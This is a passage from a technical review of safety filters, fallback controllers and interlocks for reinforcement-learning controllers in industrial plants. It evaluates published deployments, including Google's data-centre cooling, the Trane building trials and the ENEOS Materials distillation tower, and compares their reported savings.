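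*A Distributed Simplex Architecture for Multi-Agent Systems* (Mehmood, Stoller and colleagues, 2020) requires a wider margin for returning control to the advanced controller than for taking it away. The trusted controller takes over when the plant could reach an unrecoverable state within one check interval, and the advanced controller returns only when the plant could not reach such a state within $m$ intervals. On the tank, one interval corresponds to 1.5 °C. With $m = 4$, the learner, which is the advanced controller here, regains control below 82.5 − 4 × 1.5 = 76.5 °C and then keeps it for at least 12 minutes.

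The wider margin prevents control from switching back and forth at every check, but an owner has to choose $m$ based on the temperatures the old controller normally maintains. With $m = 12$, the return threshold would be 64.5 °C. The old controller normally keeps the water above 65 °C, so the learner might never regain control. The wider margin also doesn't guarantee a minimum dwell time for the old controller, and the program still has to prepare each controller for a smooth transfer.

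### Simulating a takeover

A single temperature threshold works for the tank, but a kiln's ability to recover depends on many measurements together. *Backup-Based Safety Filters* (Kim, Menon and colleagues, 2026) reviews several methods that instead simulate the backup controller taking over. One of them, model predictive shielding, simulates the new controller for one check interval and the backup controller after that. It accepts the new controller for that interval only if the whole simulated path stays within the limits and ends in a state that the backup can hold.

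Simulating a handover to the old controller can block a learner that would have stayed safe by itself. Suppose the water is at 81.5 °C with the burner on, and the learner will switch the burner off in three minutes, when the water reaches 83 °C. The simulation hands over to the old controller at that moment. The old controller closes the valve slowly, the simulated temperature reaches 85.5 °C, and the program rejects the learner.

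The gatekeeper method tests several takeover times and picks the latest safe one. If the old controller takes over after six minutes instead, the learner has already switched the burner off and the temperature stays near 83 °C, so gatekeeper lets the learner continue. Kim and colleagues prove that gatekeeper lets the learner act in every state where model predictive shielding does, and sometimes in others. They tested it on simulated moving objects that had to avoid obstacles. On a plant, this extra freedom is safe only if gatekeeper predicts the learner's actions correctly. If the learner's program crashes before it switches off the burner, the old controller may have too little time to recover.

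### Correcting actions with a learned cost model

All of these filters need to know where the limits are and how the plant behaves near them. Members of the HOFLON team tried to learn a correction from plant records alone. Durkin, Stolte and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Deployment of Offline Reinforcement Learning via Input Convex Action Correction*, trained a neural network $\hat c(s,a)$ to predict a cost, defined as the error in polymer concentration plus the error in temperature. Before each action reaches the reactor, the program moves it a small step in the direction that lowers the predicted cost:

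$$a_{\text{corrected}} = a_{\text{learned}} - \eta \, \nabla_a \hat c(s, a_{\text{learned}})$$

Engineers choose the constant step size $\eta$. The network is input-convex, which means that in any given state, the predicted cost forms a single bowl over the actions. A small enough step downhill therefore always moves towards the lowest predicted cost and can't get stuck in a smaller dip.

The team tested the correction on a simulated polymer reactor during start-up and during changes between two products. The records again came from randomly tuned PI controllers. In the scores below, the worst recorded run is 0 and the best is 100, and each learned policy's score is an average over 100 runs.

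| Task | PI controllers in the records | Imitation policy | Imitation policy, corrected | IQL | IQL, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start-up | 39.4 | 41.2 | 66.2 | 98.6 | 96.7 |
| Change to hotter product | 52.6 | 72.6 | 80.8 | 89.0 | 90.4 |
| Change to cooler product | 41.4 | 4.7 | 66.9 | 88.4 | 88.9 |
| Average | 44.5 | 39.5 | 71.3 | 92.0 | 92.3 |

The correction turned a poor imitation policy into a reasonable one, but it barely changed the average score of the policy trained with IQL, the offline RL method. It helped IQL most in the worst start-up run, raising the score from 72.7 to 81.1.

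The convex network's corrections controlled the reactor more reliably than those of an ordinary network, even though it predicted costs less accurately, with an average error of 2.20 compared with 0.47. Choosing between the two by prediction error alone would therefore have selected the less reliable controller. The networks often disagreed about whether to raise or lower the coolant temperature. Durkin and colleagues suggest that the ordinary network relied mostly on the state and learned little about the effect of the actions.

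The correction doesn't block unsafe actions, although the paper calls it a safety layer. The cost measures distance from the setpoint, and nothing in the correction enforces the reactor's temperature limit, even though the reaction can run away at about 365 K. The paper reports that the corrected imitation policy stayed within safe bounds during the change to the cooler product, which is the task with the least risk of overheating. The correction also made that policy overshoot its targets early in the run, and the team had to tune the step size to keep the overshoot small. A plant owner could use the method to improve a policy but would still need a separate filter to enforce the temperature limit.

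### Penalties during training

Another approach is to train the policy to avoid violations and then let it act without a filter. *A Safe Reinforcement Learning Algorithm for Supervisory Control of Power Plants* (Sun, Khairy and colleagues, 2024) tested this on a simulated 320 MW nuclear plant. The policy set the plant's power output to follow changing demand, while PID controllers below it operated the reactor and pumps. Two temperatures at a heat exchanger had to stay within limits because repeated temperature swings can make components fail.

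Training subtracted a penalty from the reward for each broken limit:

$$\hat r = r - \sum_k \lambda_k C_k$$

$C_k$ is 1 if the plant is breaking limit $k$ and 0 otherwise. The weight $\lambda_k$, called a Lagrange multiplier, started at zero and rose as long as the policy broke the limit too often. The limits therefore had no effect on the policy at first, and it learned to stay within them as the penalties grew, so this training should be done in a simulator.

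With rising multipliers, the policy spent 0.15% of the time outside the limits over 30 test runs. With fixed penalties, it spent 0.33% to 37% of the time outside them, depending on the weight. The best fixed weights came close to the result with rising multipliers, so the main benefit of the multipliers was that the team didn't have to search for a good weight by hand.

A penalty makes violations less attractive but doesn't prevent them. If breaking the tank's limit saves €0.70 and the penalty is €0.50, the best policy breaks it. With a larger penalty, a well-trained policy usually complies, but nothing blocks the unsafe actions it still takes. Breaking a limit 0.15% of the time adds up to 13 hours a year, which may be tolerable for a limit that guards against gradual wear but not for a boiler's pressure limit. Sun and colleagues classify their own method as one that encourages constraint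 satisfaction. Su and colleagues separate Lagrangian methods and penalties, which can't guarantee that a policy respects its limits, from projection, shields and safety layers, which can in theory.

The policy also performed worse when the team moved it from the simplified model used for training to a detailed simulator. It followed demand at first, but its actions began to oscillate as one temperature approached its limit, which destabilised other parts of the plant. This happened even though the team had already restricted how fast the power command could change. Sun and colleagues suspect that the simplified model was trained only on smooth changes in demand and did not reproduce the reactor's response to abrupt ones.

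*Artificial Intelligence for Energy Optimization in Data Centers* (Ullah, Begum and Ullah, 2026) cites a cooling study in which a policy first imitated an existing controller and a filter then corrected its actions. This led to far fewer temperature violations than using penalties in the reward. Of the 28 control studies the review classified from their abstracts, 18 used only simulation, while five reached physical hardware or a production site.

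### Models, sensors and the old controller

Krasowski and colleagues require a model that covers every way the real plant could behave, including disturbances. The model can be crude as long as its errors are on the safe side. The tank's threshold assumes that the water never warms faster than 0.5 °C a minute. If a technician fits a burner that heats it by 0.7 °C a minute and nobody updates the monitor, the water could reach 86.6 °C after a takeover at 81 °C.

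Sensors can fail in the same way. If the thermometer reads 2 °C low, the monitor acts when the display shows 81 °C but the water is at 83 °C, and the temperature can then reach 87 °C. An owner who expects errors of up to 2 °C has to lower the threshold to 79 °C, which would prevent the learner from heating the water to 80 °C.

A disturbance can also push the plant past its limit despite the filter. Once the water reaches 85.5 °C, no plan can keep it below 85 °C, so the filter's optimisation has no solution. *Predictive control barrier functions* (2021) adds a recovery mechanism that temporarily relaxes the limits and steers the plant back to where the filter works normally.

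The assumption about the old controller is the easiest to overlook. The controller's safety record comes from the states in which it kept the plant, and a learner may move the plant into other states. The tank's old rule still works there because it turns the burner off at any temperature above 75 °C. But if a learner let a cement kiln fall to half its normal load and the monitor then returned control to one of F. L. Smidth's kiln controllers, that controller would be running the kiln in a state that its designers had left to the operators. Engineers can test such takeovers in a simulator or trigger them deliberately on the plant, starting with small departures from normal operation.

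The existing controller may also be the wrong fallback. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) points out that the safe controller in a Simplex system doesn't need to do everything the advanced one does. Mehmood, Stoller and colleagues designed their safe controller only to move the system towards safer states as quickly as possible, which lets the advanced controller keep control for longer. On the tank, a program that shut off the fuel and stopped the rise within one minute would allow a threshold of 83 °C instead of 81 °C. But the household would eventually run out of hot water, which the old controller would keep supplying. An owner could use both, with the old controller taking over at 81 °C and the shut-off at 83 °C.

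Many old controllers have worked for years without proof that they are safe. *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021) shows that checks during operation can replace such a proof. In simulations of robots and F-16 aircraft, the system stayed safe even though its controllers occasionally issued unsafe commands. This approach would suit an old expert system that nobody fully understands any more, but the checks still need a reliable model of the plant.

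### How interventions affect learning

When a filter changes an action, the learner can attribute the result to the wrong action. Suppose the learner proposes switching the burner on at 84 °C and the filter switches it off. The water stays below 85 °C and the plant burns no fuel. If the program records this result under "on", the critic learns that heating at 84 °C is safe and uses no fuel, and the learner will keep proposing it. The program should therefore record the action that the plant received.

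Many designs also subtract a penalty from the reward whenever the filter intervenes, as Electronic Design recommends for industrial shields. Krasowski and colleagues found that this improved training in their experiments. But too large a penalty could teach the learner to stay far from the limit, and the tank would then lose the savings from heating to 80 °C. Phan and colleagues instead retrain the learner after it proposes unsafe actions, which made the learner itself safer in simulations of a ground rover and an artificial pancreas.

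A learner that has always worked behind a filter may depend on it. It might propose full power at 84 °C every afternoon because the filter always reduces the power to a safe level. The owner therefore can't assume the filter is safe to remove just because the tank has never overheated. The number of interventions is better evidence of whether the learner is safe alone than the number of violations, and a sudden rise in interventions may also mean that the plant has changed.

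Frequent intervention is also bad for the plant. *A predictive safety filter for learning-based racing control* (2021) describes rapid fluctuations between the proposed and the corrected command when a vehicle drives along the edge of its permitted area. The filter reduces them by penalizing quick changes to the command. In a plant, similar fluctuations would wear out valves. If takeovers leave the old controller running the plant half the time, the owner can expect only about half the savings.

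### Why interlocks stay separate

Plants can combine several of these protections, as Google did with eight safety mechanisms in its data-centre cooling system. But most of these protections are programs that share measurements, computers or models with the controllers they supervise. A faulty thermometer therefore gives the learner, the old controller and the monitor the same wrong reading. Only the tank's interlock, which has its own sensor, still shuts off the burner at 85 °C.

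The interlock has to be independent of both the old controller and the learner. If engineers put it in the old controller's program, a crash of that program would disable both the fallback and the last protection. Neither controller should be able to change the interlock's limit or reset the interlock after a trip.

An interlock can't replace the other protections either, because it sometimes fails. Suppose it fails once in every 100 times it has to act. If the old controller lets the tank reach 85 °C once a year, the interlock will fail on average once in 100 years, but with a learner that does so once a week, the same interlock will fail about once every two years. On a larger plant, every successful trip also leads to a dangerous restart.

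The monitor should therefore act early enough that the interlock rarely trips. With a threshold of 81 °C, an ordinary takeover can bring the water up to the trip point. The owner could instead plan for a peak of 84 °C, which lowers the threshold to 80 °C and leaves one degree below the trip point for small errors in the model or the thermometer.

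## What happened in working plants

Since 2016, companies and research teams have used learned models to advise on or directly control data centres, commercial buildings, chemical plants and a fusion experiment. Some of these models replaced a programmed controller that already worked, while others took over valves that operators had been moving by hand. The projects measured their results differently, so their reported savings are hard to compare.

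### Google's data centres

The thousands of servers in Google's data centres need constant cooling, and rules programmed on site used to choose the cooling equipment's settings. In 2016, Google and its AI company DeepMind added a system that recommended better settings. Operators checked each recommendation, decided whether to apply it, and made the change themselves. This stage is called advisory operation. Google (2016) reported that machine learning had cut the energy used for cooling by up to 40%, a best case rather than an average.

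The operators learned from the advice, for example that it was better to spread the cooling load over more machines. But *Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control* (Gamble and Gao, 2018) reports that they found carrying out the recommendations took too much effort and supervision. The operators asked whether the system could achieve similar savings without their having to do this work. By August 2018, it was directly controlling the cooling at several data centres.

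Every five minutes, the system collects readings from thousands of sensors and sends them to neural networks in the cloud. The networks predict how different combinations of settings would affect energy use and temperature. The system picks the combination with the lowest predicted energy use that satisfies the safety constraints and sends it back to the site.

Google's eight safety mechanisms work at different points in this process. Before choosing an action, the program discards any whose effects it can't predict with confidence. It checks the chosen action against constraints that the operators wrote, and the local control system then checks it against its own limits. The cloud program and the site stay in constant communication, and a monitor checks for violations. If one occurs, the plant automatically and gradually moves to a neutral state. The old rules remain as a backup, and operators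 can return control to them at any time.

Google also restricted the system to a narrower operating range than it could have used, giving up some savings for reliability. It planned to widen the range as the technology matured.

When direct control launched in 2017, the plants used 12% less energy per unit of cooling than in the past. Nine months later, the reduction was about 30%. Gamble and Gao attribute the improvement to more training data, which grew from about 12 million examples to more than 80 million over the same period.

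The weather may also have contributed. One operator was impressed that the system learned to use winter conditions to produce colder water. The published graph shows a trailing twelve-month average, but the system had been in direct control for less than a year, so the first points can't have covered all four seasons. Google also compared the system with past performance instead of running the old rules alongside it, so any equipment repairs or upgrades since then would count towards the 30% saving. It is also unclear whether the baseline includes the years when the system only advised operators. If it doesn't, part of the saving may have come from operators following that advice.

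Data Centre Magazine (2026) still repeats the older figure, crediting the system with a 40% reduction across Google's global data centres but omitting the words "up to".

### Whether Google's system used RL

MIT Technology Review's *Google just gave control over data center cooling to an AI* (2018) calls the technique RL, a term Gamble and Gao never use. They describe networks that predict the results of candidate actions and a program that picks the best one, which would also fit a predictive controller with a learned model. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics* (Rawat, 2026) therefore does not count the data centres as a confirmed use of RL unless a public primary source shows that they use it.

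The 2022 paper on the Trane trials comes close to being such a source. Luo and colleagues, most of whom worked at DeepMind or Google, write that the trials' core RL algorithm is similar to the one in Google's data centres. The trials' algorithm can reasonably be called RL because it repeatedly retrained on the results of its own decisions. If the data-centre system did the same, as its growing training set suggests, it can be called RL too. But the two algorithms may differ, and Google has not published the data-centre algorithm in the same detail.

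### How the Trane learner chose its actions

The Trane trials took place on a university campus and in a complex with a shopping centre, restaurants, apartments and a clinic. Rules supplied by Trane had run both cooling plants. The learned policy took over twelve of their settings, including water temperatures, flow rates and the number of pumps and cooling towers in use. The feedback loops below the rules still operated the equipment, and the building management system could still change an unsafe command.

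Every five minutes, the learner made a decision in four steps:

1. It generated up to 100,000 combinations of settings that satisfied all 59 constraints on the actions. Most were close to the current settings, so that the learner could make fine adjustments.
2. Ten neural networks predicted the plant's average power use over the next 15 minutes for each combination. They also predicted the highest or lowest value of each of 24 constrained readings, such as the temperature of the chilled water.
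3. It discarded every combination that might break one of those 24 constraints.
4. It chose one of the remaining combinations.

The ten networks had the same design but started from different random values, so they tended to disagree about actions that were rare in the data. The learner used their average prediction $\mu$ and the standard deviation $\sigma$ of their predictions. For each constrained reading $c$ with an upper limit $u$, an action $a$ had to satisfy

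$$\mu_c(a) + \sigma_c(a) \le u$$

In 95% of decisions, the learner then chose the action with the lowest $\mu_E(a) + \sigma_E(a)$, where $E$ is the energy use. In the other 5%, it explored by picking at random, favouring actions with a low $\mu_E(a) - \sigma_E(a)$ because those might use very little energy.

For example, suppose the chilled water must stay at or below 7.2 °C and three combinations remain after the first step.

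| Combination | Predicted power (kW) | Predicted highest temperature (°C) | Temperature with margin (°C) | Cautious power estimate (kW) | Hopeful power estimate (kW) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 400 ± 5 | 6.8 ± 0.2 | 7.0 | 405 | 395 |
| B | 385 ± 30 | 6.9 ± 0.2 | 7.1 | 415 | 355 |
| C | 370 ± 10 | 7.1 ± 0.3 | 7.4 | – | – |

Combination C has the lowest predicted power use, but the learner discards it because the water might get too warm. It normally chooses A, for which the networks make similar predictions. When it explores, it is more likely to choose B. If B does use only 355 kW, the data used to train the next day's networks will show it.

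The learner made 288 decisions on each day it was in control, and about 14 of them were exploratory. The constraints applied to exploratory actions too. The learner could always obey the 59 constraints on actions, because it could check them before acting. It could obey the other 24 only if its predictions were right, and the weather or a sudden change in demand could make those predictions wrong. The building managers accepted a few violations of these 24 but none of the 59.

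The learner planned only 15 minutes ahead. This was too short to decide how many chillers to run, because a chiller was not allowed to switch on and off more than once every two hours. The engineers therefore wrote a separate rule for the number of chillers. Because this rule handled the decision that needed the most foresight, the trials provide little evidence of how well RL plans over longer periods.

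### Why the team discarded the old rules' records

The team had less than a year of records of operation under the old rules and no accurate simulator. The rules varied many settings so little that networks trained on these records ignored those settings. The networks still predicted power use well, so the usual measure of accuracy did not reveal the problem.

The team therefore tested whether each network correctly predicted the effect of changing one setting. Engineers knew, for example, that running a second chiller wastes energy at a cooling load of 700 kW but saves energy at 2,800 kW. They took a recorded situation, changed the number of chillers in the data and checked whether the predicted power moved in the right direction by about the right amount. They eventually tested a few dozen such relationships, and the combined score became the main criterion for deploying a new model.

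The engineers reduced the networks' inputs from 176 available measurements to 50 and gave different groups of predictions different inputs, so that the networks would respond to the settings. They accepted that this sometimes increased the overall prediction error. The model with the smallest error was not necessarily the best one for control, as was also the case with the convex cost network in the HOFLON team's later work.

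Even then, the networks didn't learn how the number of condenser water pumps affected energy use, although these pumps need a lot of power. The team eventually trained only on days when the learner had been in control. This meant discarding the data from the old rules, which was roughly ten times as much, but the learner's days contained a much wider variety of settings. The engineers could not measure how much each of these changes helped, because each comparison would have needed a long separate trial.

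### When control went back to the rules

At both sites, the old rules controlled the plant at first. The learner could send recommendations at any time, but the plant did not apply them until an operator of the building management system turned on a switch.

Control could return to the rules automatically if the learner broke a constraint by more than a tolerable amount, or if it produced no action because of a software fault or contradictory constraints. The learner's developers and Trane could also switch it off by hand whenever they were uncomfortable with its recommendations, and Trane then had to switch it back on manually.

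Like the one in Darmstadt, this fallback reacts to violations instead of preventing them, so prevention depended mostly on the learner's predictions. Investigating why control had returned to the rules also helped the engineers find faults, including some problems with sensor data that they would otherwise have missed.

Luo and colleagues don't report how often control went back to the rules. An owner would find this figure useful, because if the learner needs a technician's attention every few days, the labor cost offsets some of the energy savings.

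### How the team measured savings of 9% and 13%

The rules and the learner controlled the plant on alternate days for about three months at each site, so that both ran in similar weather. The team excluded the first two hours after every handover from the comparison. Otherwise, if the learner left the water too warm at midnight, the energy used to cool it would count against the rules and make the learner look better than it was. The exclusion removes about 8% of the data, including any energy wasted by the handover itself, but handovers would be rare in permanent operation.

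The weather was still not identical, so the team sorted the hours by outside temperature and cooling load and compared only hours in the same group. It then averaged the savings, weighted by the time spent in each group. Suppose there are only two groups:

| Conditions | Rules | Learner | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hot | 500 kW | 490 kW | 2% |
| Mild | 300 kW | 255 kW | 15% |

If hot and mild conditions were equally common, the learner would save 8.5% on this measure. But suppose three-quarters of the learner's days were mild, compared with half of the days under the rules. The learner would then average 314 kW and the rules 400 kW. Comparing these averages would show a saving of almost 22%, most of it due to the weather.

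The measured savings were 9% at one site and 13% at the other, and the learner satisfied the constraints about as often as the rules did. Engineers had tuned the rules while preparing the buildings for the learner, so the learner had to beat a better controller than most buildings have. A learner might save more in an average building.

Both trials took place between the warm and cool seasons, which also favoured the learner because it saved most when the weather was cool and the load was low. On hot days, the equipment runs close to full capacity, leaving little to optimise. Savings over a whole year could therefore be lower, especially in a hot climate. Savings grew during the trial, but Luo and colleagues give software fixes and cooler autumn weather as possible reasons, as well as better training data.

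Some of the savings came from running the cooling towers harder than the existing rules required. This gave the chillers colder water, which cut their power use enough to save energy overall. The learner also compensated for badly calibrated thermometers. In one case, the chiller's sensor read 2 °F higher than the sensor that the constraint applied to, so the learner set the chiller to 47 °F to get water at the permitted maximum of 45 °F. This saved energy, but once a technician fixed the chiller's sensor, the same setting would produce water at 47 °F and break the limit, so the learner would need to detect the change quickly.

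### ENEOS Materials

ENEOS Materials makes synthetic rubber in Yokkaichi, Japan, using butadiene that it separates from other hydrocarbons by distillation. Much of the process was already automatic, but operators adjusted two valves on one distillation tower by hand about every 15 minutes. They had to keep the liquid level in the tower stable while recovering as much waste heat as possible to reduce the tower's steam use.

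The learned policy took over this task. It replaced manual adjustments rather than a working controller, because ENEOS Materials deliberately chose a task that conventional control had not solved. Control Global's *How ENEOS put reinforcement learning in control of a chemical plant*, coverage sponsored by the supplier Yokogawa, describes how the two companies introduced the policy.

The policy was first trained in a simulator built from plant data. Engineers checked its actions, its safety and its likely energy savings. If they couldn't explain its behaviour or the savings were unclear, they sent it back for more training. Yokogawa and the Nara Institute of Science and Technology developed the algorithm, called FKDPP. According to Yokogawa (2022), it can learn a robust policy from a limited number of trials even when a plant has many sensors and valves.

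For the next six months, the policy only recommended settings. Operators reviewed them and typed the ones they accepted into the plant's control system. The policy then moved the valves itself, within limits set by rules. The existing alarms and interlocks stayed active, and operators could switch the policy off and return to conventional operation.

From 17 January to 21 February 2022, the policy controlled the valves for 35 days without a manual takeover or any product outside its specification. Operators adjusting the valves every 15 minutes would have had to do so about 3,360 times in that period. However, 35 days is limited evidence of reliability, because a policy that needed a takeover once every 12 days on average would still have about a 5% chance of running that long without one.

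The longer record is stronger evidence. The policy remained in control for most of the following year, while the outside temperature varied by about 40 °C and the feed composition changed daily. Yokogawa (2023) announced that ENEOS Materials had officially adopted it. Control Global later reported that the policy had been in routine use for more than four years, including regular shutdowns and maintenance, without any problems caused by the model. By the same reasoning as before, four years without a problem would be unlikely if problems occurred more often than about once every 16 months.

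The policy reduced steam use by about 40% compared with manual control. Part of that saving may be due to the fact that an operator with other duties can't keep adjusting two valves perfectly all day. A well-tuned automatic controller might have achieved some of the same saving. ENEOS Materials and Yokogawa considered conventional control inadequate for this task, but no published test compares the learned policy with a new conventional controller on the same tower.

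The ENEOS policy also has an unusual fallback, because people have to resume adjusting the valves themselves when an operator switches it off. In Google's data centres, a program can take over within seconds. After four years, the ENEOS operators may be out of practice, like operators who rarely restart a plant. Yokogawa's *"A world's first" is now routine* confirms that the policy is still in normal use, so ENEOS has to maintain its operators' manual skill for as long as it relies on the policy.

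### What advisory operation can show

Google's data centre operators found it laborious to act on recommendations from a learned policy, while operators at ENEOS Materials worked with such recommendations for six months. One likely reason is that rules already determined the settings in Google's data centres, so every recommendation gave operators an extra task. At ENEOS Materials, operators already had to adjust the valves every 15 minutes, so a recommendation only changed the number they entered.

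An advisory trial tests more than a shadow trial, because the plant carries out the recommendations that operators accept. If the owner of the hot-water tank accepts a recommendation to heat early, the next recommendation is based on the hotter water, and the trial can show whether heating early saved money.

A trial in which operators can reject a policy's recommendations doesn't show what would have happened if the rejected actions had been carried out. If an operator accepts 80% of the recommendations and rejects the 20% that look risky, the results reflect the combined performance of the operator and the policy. The policy alone could do worse if some of the rejected actions were dangerous, or better if the operator rejected good actions only because they were unfamiliar. Engineers can learn more by recording the reason for every rejection and testing the rejected actions in a simulator.

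The German chemical company Evonik has so far used learned models only to advise operators. At its sites in Marl and Antwerp, the models draw on more than a million simulations calculated in advance and combine machine learning with equations for chemistry and heat flows. They recommend settings within seconds, and operators review these recommendations before changing anything. After Evonik introduced a dashboard with the recommendations in late 2024, daily steam use in a 1-butene distillation process fell by an average of 6%. Chemical Processing reports that the product stayed within specification and that Evonik is developing automatic transfer of the results to its control systems.

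The Evonik models predict the plant's behavior and search for good settings. Nothing in the published description suggests that they learn a policy by RL. The 6% comes from comparing the periods before and after the dashboard was introduced. This comparison can't separate the effect of the advice from the effects of other changes, such as lower production or a new batch of raw material, unless the analysis corrects for them.

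In Singapore, Evonik started a separate trial with the software company Imubit in April 2026. Models trained on plant data estimate how much useful life a catalyst has left and compare how different operating choices affect output, energy costs and stability. Evonik and Imubit (2026) say that operators and engineers receive the results only as advice, and that Evonik will review them before deciding on any further step. The companies are also agreeing on baselines and measurement methods during the trial, which should make the eventual result easier to judge than if they chose a baseline afterwards.

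### Aramco's Fadhili gas plant

The Saudi oil company Aramco uses the same Yokogawa algorithm at its Fadhili gas plant, where several learned policies control the unit that removes acidic gases from natural gas. The unit washes the gas with a liquid containing amines, chemicals that absorb the acidic gases, and then heats the liquid with steam so it can be reused. Too little amine or steam leaves impurities in the gas, while too much wastes energy.

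As in Yokkaichi, engineers first built a detailed simulator and used it to train the policies and test them against many kinds of disturbance. Yokogawa then introduced the policies in one part of the unit at a time. This limits the damage a faulty policy can do and helps engineers find the cause of a problem, because only one part has changed. Finally, Yokogawa connected the policies to the plant's existing control system and left the interlocks in place.

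Engineer Live's *AI agency* reports preliminary reductions of 10 to 15% in amine and steam use and about 5% in electricity use. Operators also report steadier operation and far fewer manual interventions. The article does not specify how long the companies measured, what they compared the policies with, or whether they corrected for weather and gas composition. The drop in manual interventions suggests that operators had been doing part of the work by hand, so the savings may again be partly relative to manual control.

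The Fadhili project shows that a second company was willing to let this algorithm control a much more hazardous process, but the savings are too poorly documented for another plant owner to use in a business case.

### The EXL-50U fusion experiment

EXL-50U already had a working PID controller, which ran the first part of each test discharge. At a fixed time, control of the plasma's vertical position switched automatically to the learned policy, and after a set period it switched back to the normal control system. Xing and colleagues froze the policy after training, so it did not learn during the tests.

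The team compared the two controllers in the same seven discharges, using the last 100 milliseconds before the policy took over and the first 100 milliseconds after. The average errors were similar, and the policy used less voltage in the control coil in all seven.

Using the same discharge for both controllers removes many differences between experiments. However, the policy always came second, so it took over a plasma that the PID controller had already steadied. Reversing the order in half of the discharges would show whether this mattered.

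In one discharge, the policy controlled the plasma for 200 milliseconds and kept it close to its target for the first half of that time. The plasma current then began to fall, as it does near the end of a discharge, and the plasma drifted and oscillated more and more. The policy had been trained on a model of different conditions and could not adapt. After control returned to the normal system, the plasma moved far from its target.

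Xing and colleagues exclude this last movement from their results because the policy was no longer in control. That is correct for a test of the policy, but a test of the handover should include the period afterwards, since the returning controller has to deal with whatever state the policy leaves behind. The falling current may have caused the movement, and a discharge run entirely under the PID controller would provide a fair comparison.

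### Comparing the evidence

The projects differ most in what they compared the learned model with.

| Site | What ran before | Use of the learned model | Comparison | Reported result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google data centres | Programmed rules | Direct control since 2017 | Past performance | 12% less energy per unit of cooling, rising to about 30% |
| Two buildings with Trane | Programmed rules, tuned beforehand | Direct control on alternate days for three months | Alternate days, matched by temperature and load | 9% and 13% less energy |
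| ENEOS Materials | Manual valve adjustments | Direct control since 2022 | Manual control | About 40% less steam |
| Aramco Fadhili | Not stated | Direct control | Not stated | 10–15% less amine and steam, about 5% less electricity |
| Evonik, 1-butene | Operators without the dashboard | Advice | Before and after | 6% less steam |
| EXL-50U | PID controller | Direct control for up to 200 milliseconds | Consecutive periods in the same discharge | Similar accuracy, less coil voltage |

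The largest savings come from the weakest comparisons, though they could still be accurate, because manual control may leave much more room for improvement than tuned rules do. Only the Trane trials repeatedly switched between the old controller and the learner over several months, so their savings of 9% and 13% are the most reliable estimates of what a learned policy can save. A company like ENEOS Materials could run a similar test by alternating weeks of manual and automatic control before it adopts a policy.

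Rawat's survey also covers RL in other industries, including advertising, ride-hailing and retail, and finds that carefully measured improvements over established methods are typically about 1 or 2%. Improvements may be larger in cooling plants, because their rules use a few fixed settings to cover many combinations of weather and load. Still, an owner who hears of a 30 or 40% saving should first ask what the company compared it with.

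The figures for every site in the table come from the companies or teams that developed or used the system. They know the plant best but also benefit from a good result. Rawat suggests that a convincing report should document what the learner controlled, how it reached the plant, what protected the plant and how the effect was measured. The Trane paper covers all four. The reports on ENEOS Materials cover the first three well but give little detail on the fourth, and the Fadhili article gives almost none.

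Companies also have little reason to announce failed trials, so published results can make a useless method look good. Suppose 20 plants try a learned policy that saves nothing on average, and chance differences in weather and demand give the measured savings a standard deviation of 5 percentage points. About three plants will measure a saving of more than 5%. If only those three publish their results, readers will see an average saving of almost 8%.

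The available reports include some setbacks. Google's operators found the recommendations too laborious, the Trane learner sometimes had no permitted action, and the EXL-50U policy deteriorated when the plasma current fell. In Darmstadt, the policy performed worse than the old rules, and the university published the result. None of these reports describes a company that tried a learned policy in a production plant and then gave it up. An owner considering a supplier can ask how many plants started a trial, how many still use the policy, and how often operators have had to take back control.

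## When replacement pays and whether the old controller can be removed

In working plants, learned policies mostly replaced manual control or rules that had a few fixed settings, so those results don't show whether a learned policy would also beat a well-tuned controller. *When (and How) to Trust the Expert* (Berthelot, Preux and Akrour, 2026) studied this in simulation by giving five learning methods the same existing controllers to start from. Berthelot works partly for Saint-Gobain, a French glass manufacturer, and one of the simulated plants is a glass furnace.

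### Five methods on four simulated tasks

Two of the four tasks resemble industrial plants. In one, two pumps feed four connected tanks, and the controller has to hold the lower two at their target levels. The other is the glass furnace, whose heating zones slowly affect each other. The remaining tasks are flying an aircraft in a circle without crashing and making a simulated cheetah run fast. PID controllers ran everything except the cheetah, which repeated a fixed pattern of leg movements.

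All five methods use the same RL algorithm, SAC, and differ only in how they involve the old controller:

- IBRL lets the critic choose between the two controllers' actions at every step, and the plant carries out the chosen one.
- Jump-start hands over to the learner partway through each episode, and earlier as training goes on.
- Warm start is a variant of jump-start in which the old controller makes every decision in the first part of training and none afterwards.
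- The residual method adds a limited correction to the old controller's action.
- EDGE, the team's own method, picks one of the two controllers at random, with odds that depend on the critic's estimates.

For each method and task, a program tried 30 combinations of algorithm settings. The team then trained the best combination 100 times from different random starting points, or 50 times for the cheetah task. Each run lasted a million decisions, or 19 years of operation for the hot-water tank. The scores below cover the last 200,000 decisions of each run.

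| Controller | Four tanks | Glass furnace | Aircraft | Cheetah |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old controller | 246 | 4,315 | 4,766 | 291 |
| RL without the old controller | 243.1 | 5,406 | −6,099 | 666.9 |
| IBRL | 239.4 | 5,413 | 9,536 | 813.5 |
| Jump-start | 239.0 | 5,405 | 9,291 | 817.5 |
| Warm start | 237.2 | 5,409 | 9,651 | 773.5 |
| Residual | 250.4 | 5,424 | 3,211 | 738.8 |
| EDGE | 242.7 | 5,416 | 9,409 | 751.2 |
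| Theoretical maximum | 500 | 5,760 | 10,000 | 1,000 |

The learners' scores average only the middle half of the runs, so the worst quarter has no effect on them. On the aircraft and cheetah tasks, some runs did far worse than the rest. A plant owner who installs a single policy could get one from such a run.

### Small gains on the tanks and the furnace

On the four tanks, only the residual method scored higher than the PID controller, by 1.8%. The other learners scored 1 to 4% lower. The residual method's lead of 4.4 points may be due to chance, because the PID score is an average of at most 20 runs that varied widely, and its standard error is about 10 points.

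In the results table of Berthelot and colleagues, the residual method scored 250.4 on the four tanks and RL without the old controller scored 243.1, a gain of 3%. On the furnace, the largest gain over RL without the old controller was 0.3%. They write that no method gained more than about 1% on the tanks or the furnace, which matches their table only for the furnace.

They also write that no method beat the old controller on either task, which is clearly wrong for the furnace. Their main measure compares each learner's gain with the largest possible gain:

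$$\text{advantage} = \frac{J - J_{\text{existing}}}{J_{\max} - J_{\text{existing}}}$$

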